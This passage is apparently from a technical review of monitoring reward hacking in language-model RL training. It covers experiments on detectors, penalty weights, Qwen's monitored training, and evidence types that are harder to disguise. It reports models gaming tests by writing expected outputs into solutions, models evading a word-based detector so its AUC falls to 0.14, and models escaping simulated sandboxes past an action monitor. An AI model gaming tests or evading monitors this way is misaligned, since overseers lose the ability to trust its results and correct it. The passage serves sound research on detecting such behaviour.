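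A trial that stopped at step 120 would have missed the word-based detector's failure. During steps 21 to 120, only 5.6% of passing training runs cheated, but over the next 120 steps 46% did. By step 240, the detector's AUC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually ranked honest solutions as more suspicious than cheating ones. The exact AUC is uncertain (the 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.78) because most of the cheating came from a few of the eight continued runs.

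The detector with 22 features, including the 15 from syntax trees, remained accurate for all 240 steps, with an AUC of 0.98 on the model's own passing runs. The tests were read-only in this experiment, so the model cheated by writing expected outputs into the solution, and the syntax-tree features never varied. The result does not show that a detector of test edits would remain accurate through training. The constant features also cannot explain why the 22-feature detector did better than the one with seven. The two may have weighted the same seven features differently, or a few unlucky runs may explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the 10.5% figure runs from 2.3% to 24.7%.

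#### Weak penalties

Detection is not enough if cheating still pays. In one setting, Jiang and colleagues added problems whose visible tests demanded a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass. They used a penalty weight of 0.5. The internal-state detector gave cheating solutions that passed an average score of 0.88 and failing attempts 0.16. The average rewards were therefore

passing by cheating: 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56

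failing: 0 − 0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08.

Between steps 140 and 240, the detector's AUC was close to 1, but cheating still earned more than an honest failure, and about 95% of passing solutions cheated. With the same scores, an honest failure would earn more only if the penalty weight exceeded 1/(0.88 − 0.16), or about 1.4. This fits the results with weights of 2 and 10, where the internal-state penalty reduced cheating to 1–5% of passing solutions. The results with a weight of 1 were less predictable, with about 30% cheating in the first 120 steps but none by steps 260 to 360.

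#### Penalties on honest work

A strong penalty can do harm if the detector also gives honest work high scores. One detector read the model's internal states after the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully. When the penalty had a weight of 10, honest passing solutions received an average penalty of 1.99 late in the first 120 steps, about twice the reward for passing. In ten runs that the researchers continued, honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts at step 120 to 2.2% at step 360, while attempts with an empty solution file rose from 41% to 90%.

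By then the model had stopped cheating, so a team that tracked only the cheating rate would have counted the training as a success. A version of the detector trained on more complete labels largely avoided the problem, keeping honest passes at 26% over steps 260 to 360. Errors in a detector's training labels can therefore do much more harm when the detector is used to train a model.

### Qwen's monitored training

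The Qwen team tried a similar approach on larger software tasks in *The Verification Horizon*. They trained one version of Qwen-Turbo with the pattern-based monitor described earlier, which lowers the reward for suspicious runs, and another without it. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and the last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Share of runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
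|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor (the "hack rate") | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering it ("clean success") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight percentage points, so a team looking only at test results would have preferred the unmonitored model. Clean success rose by 20 points, which suggests that the monitored model learned to solve many tasks itself instead of finding existing solutions.

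But the same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result. A run counted as clean if it matched none of the monitor's patterns, so the improvement could include shortcuts that the monitor did not recognise. A separate check, such as human review of a random sample of the clean passes, would show how many of them used such shortcuts. This matters because a detector can miss most cheating, as in the experiment with the word-based detector, which scored 339 of the 344 cheating solutions late in training as innocent.

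The results also provide little evidence about test tampering, because the patterns mostly concerned looking up solutions, which usually leaves a distinctive command in the log. Whether a changed expected value is right depends on the task, so a penalty for test edits could easily discourage legitimate ones like the edit in run C. No published experiment measures this effect in large projects.

### Keeping a detector up to date

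A detector can become less accurate even if nobody uses it as a penalty, because new models may tamper in ways that its training data did not include. Jiang and colleagues trained one internal-state detector only on runs with editable tests, where nearly all the cheating was test tampering. It reached an AUC of 0.990 on new problems with editable tests, but only 0.671 when the tests were read-only and the model cheated in its solution. Adding read-only examples to the training data raised the AUC on read-only runs to 0.997 and slightly lowered the AUC on editable runs, to 0.974.

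Changes in the number of alarms do not show whether a detector is getting worse. The narrow detector in the earlier worked example, with 60% recall, flags about 20 of every 1,000 sessions when 2% of them contain tampering. That number falls to about 14 if an updated agent tampers half as often, or if it tampers as often as before but the detector's recall drops to 30%. To tell these cases apart, reviewers have to label a random sample of the new agent's sessions, including some the detector did not flag.

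The false alarm rate can also change. Jiang and colleagues trained a model against the word-based detector, then applied the seven-feature detector to its solutions. The seven-feature detector gave 17% of the honest passing solutions a score above 0.5, compared with 7% in the original test data. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore produce too many false alarms for another.

A second detector not used in training can serve as a check, but it should use different evidence from the first. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge that supplied the penalty and by 30% to 34% for three other judges that the model had never trained against, on the same runs. In *HACKTRACE*, a detector based on the model's internal states still flagged 96% of the cheating solutions produced under the word-based penalty.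 The experiments used different models and tasks, but they suggest that a detector that uses other evidence offers more protection than another judge reading the same text.

The Qwen team adds detection patterns during training after its reviewers find new shortcuts. After each update, a team should measure the detector's errors again on recent sessions. Running the old and new versions on the same sessions would also show whether a change in the number of alarms came from the detector or the agent.

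### Evidence that is costlier to disguise

An agent can change its explanation or the wording of its code without changing what the code does. The result of running the original test is harder to change. In run B, the original test keeps failing until the code returns 1.5. Code that works only for that one input would still pass, so held-out tests are still needed. The table compares the experimental support for different kinds of evidence.

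| Evidence | Who produces it | What happened in training experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The agent | Reasoning became less revealing when a monitor penalised it |
| Wording of the final files | The agent | The detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 |
| Expected outputs copied into the solution | The agent | A detector of them still had an AUC of 0.96 after training against the word-based detector |
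| Results of rerunning the original tests | The reviewer | A penalty based on them kept hacking at about 0% |
| File hashes from before and after each test run | The test harness | No published test |

In *Steering RL Training*, one detector flagged solutions that passed the model's own replacement tests but failed the original ones. When training penalized flagged solutions, hacking stayed at about its level before training, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. But the same tests also defined what counted as hacking. The experiment also used short problems with a single loophole, so extending the result to test edits in large projects is an inference.

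No published experiment appears to have trained an agent against file hashes. Ranking hashes above wording and stated reasons is therefore also an inference. It is based on who controls the record, and it assumes that the agent cannot write to the stored hashes. The result for copied outputs suggests that some evidence survives rewording, because the cheating solutions still needed those outputs to pass. However, the model was being trained against a different detector at the time. When the penalty came from the copied-output detector instead, some cheating persisted.

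Records of an agent's actions can also be unreliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

Evidence can be difficult to interpret even when an agent can't easily disguise it. In both run B and run C, the test file's hash changes and the original test fails on the finished code. A person or a language model still has to decide whether the issue called for the new value, and a persuasive explanation from the agent can mislead either of them. The judge might avoid this by stating the required behaviour from the task alone and comparing it with the test results before reading the agent's explanation. Nobody appears to have tested whether this order makes a judge more reliable when an agent has been trained against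 that judge.
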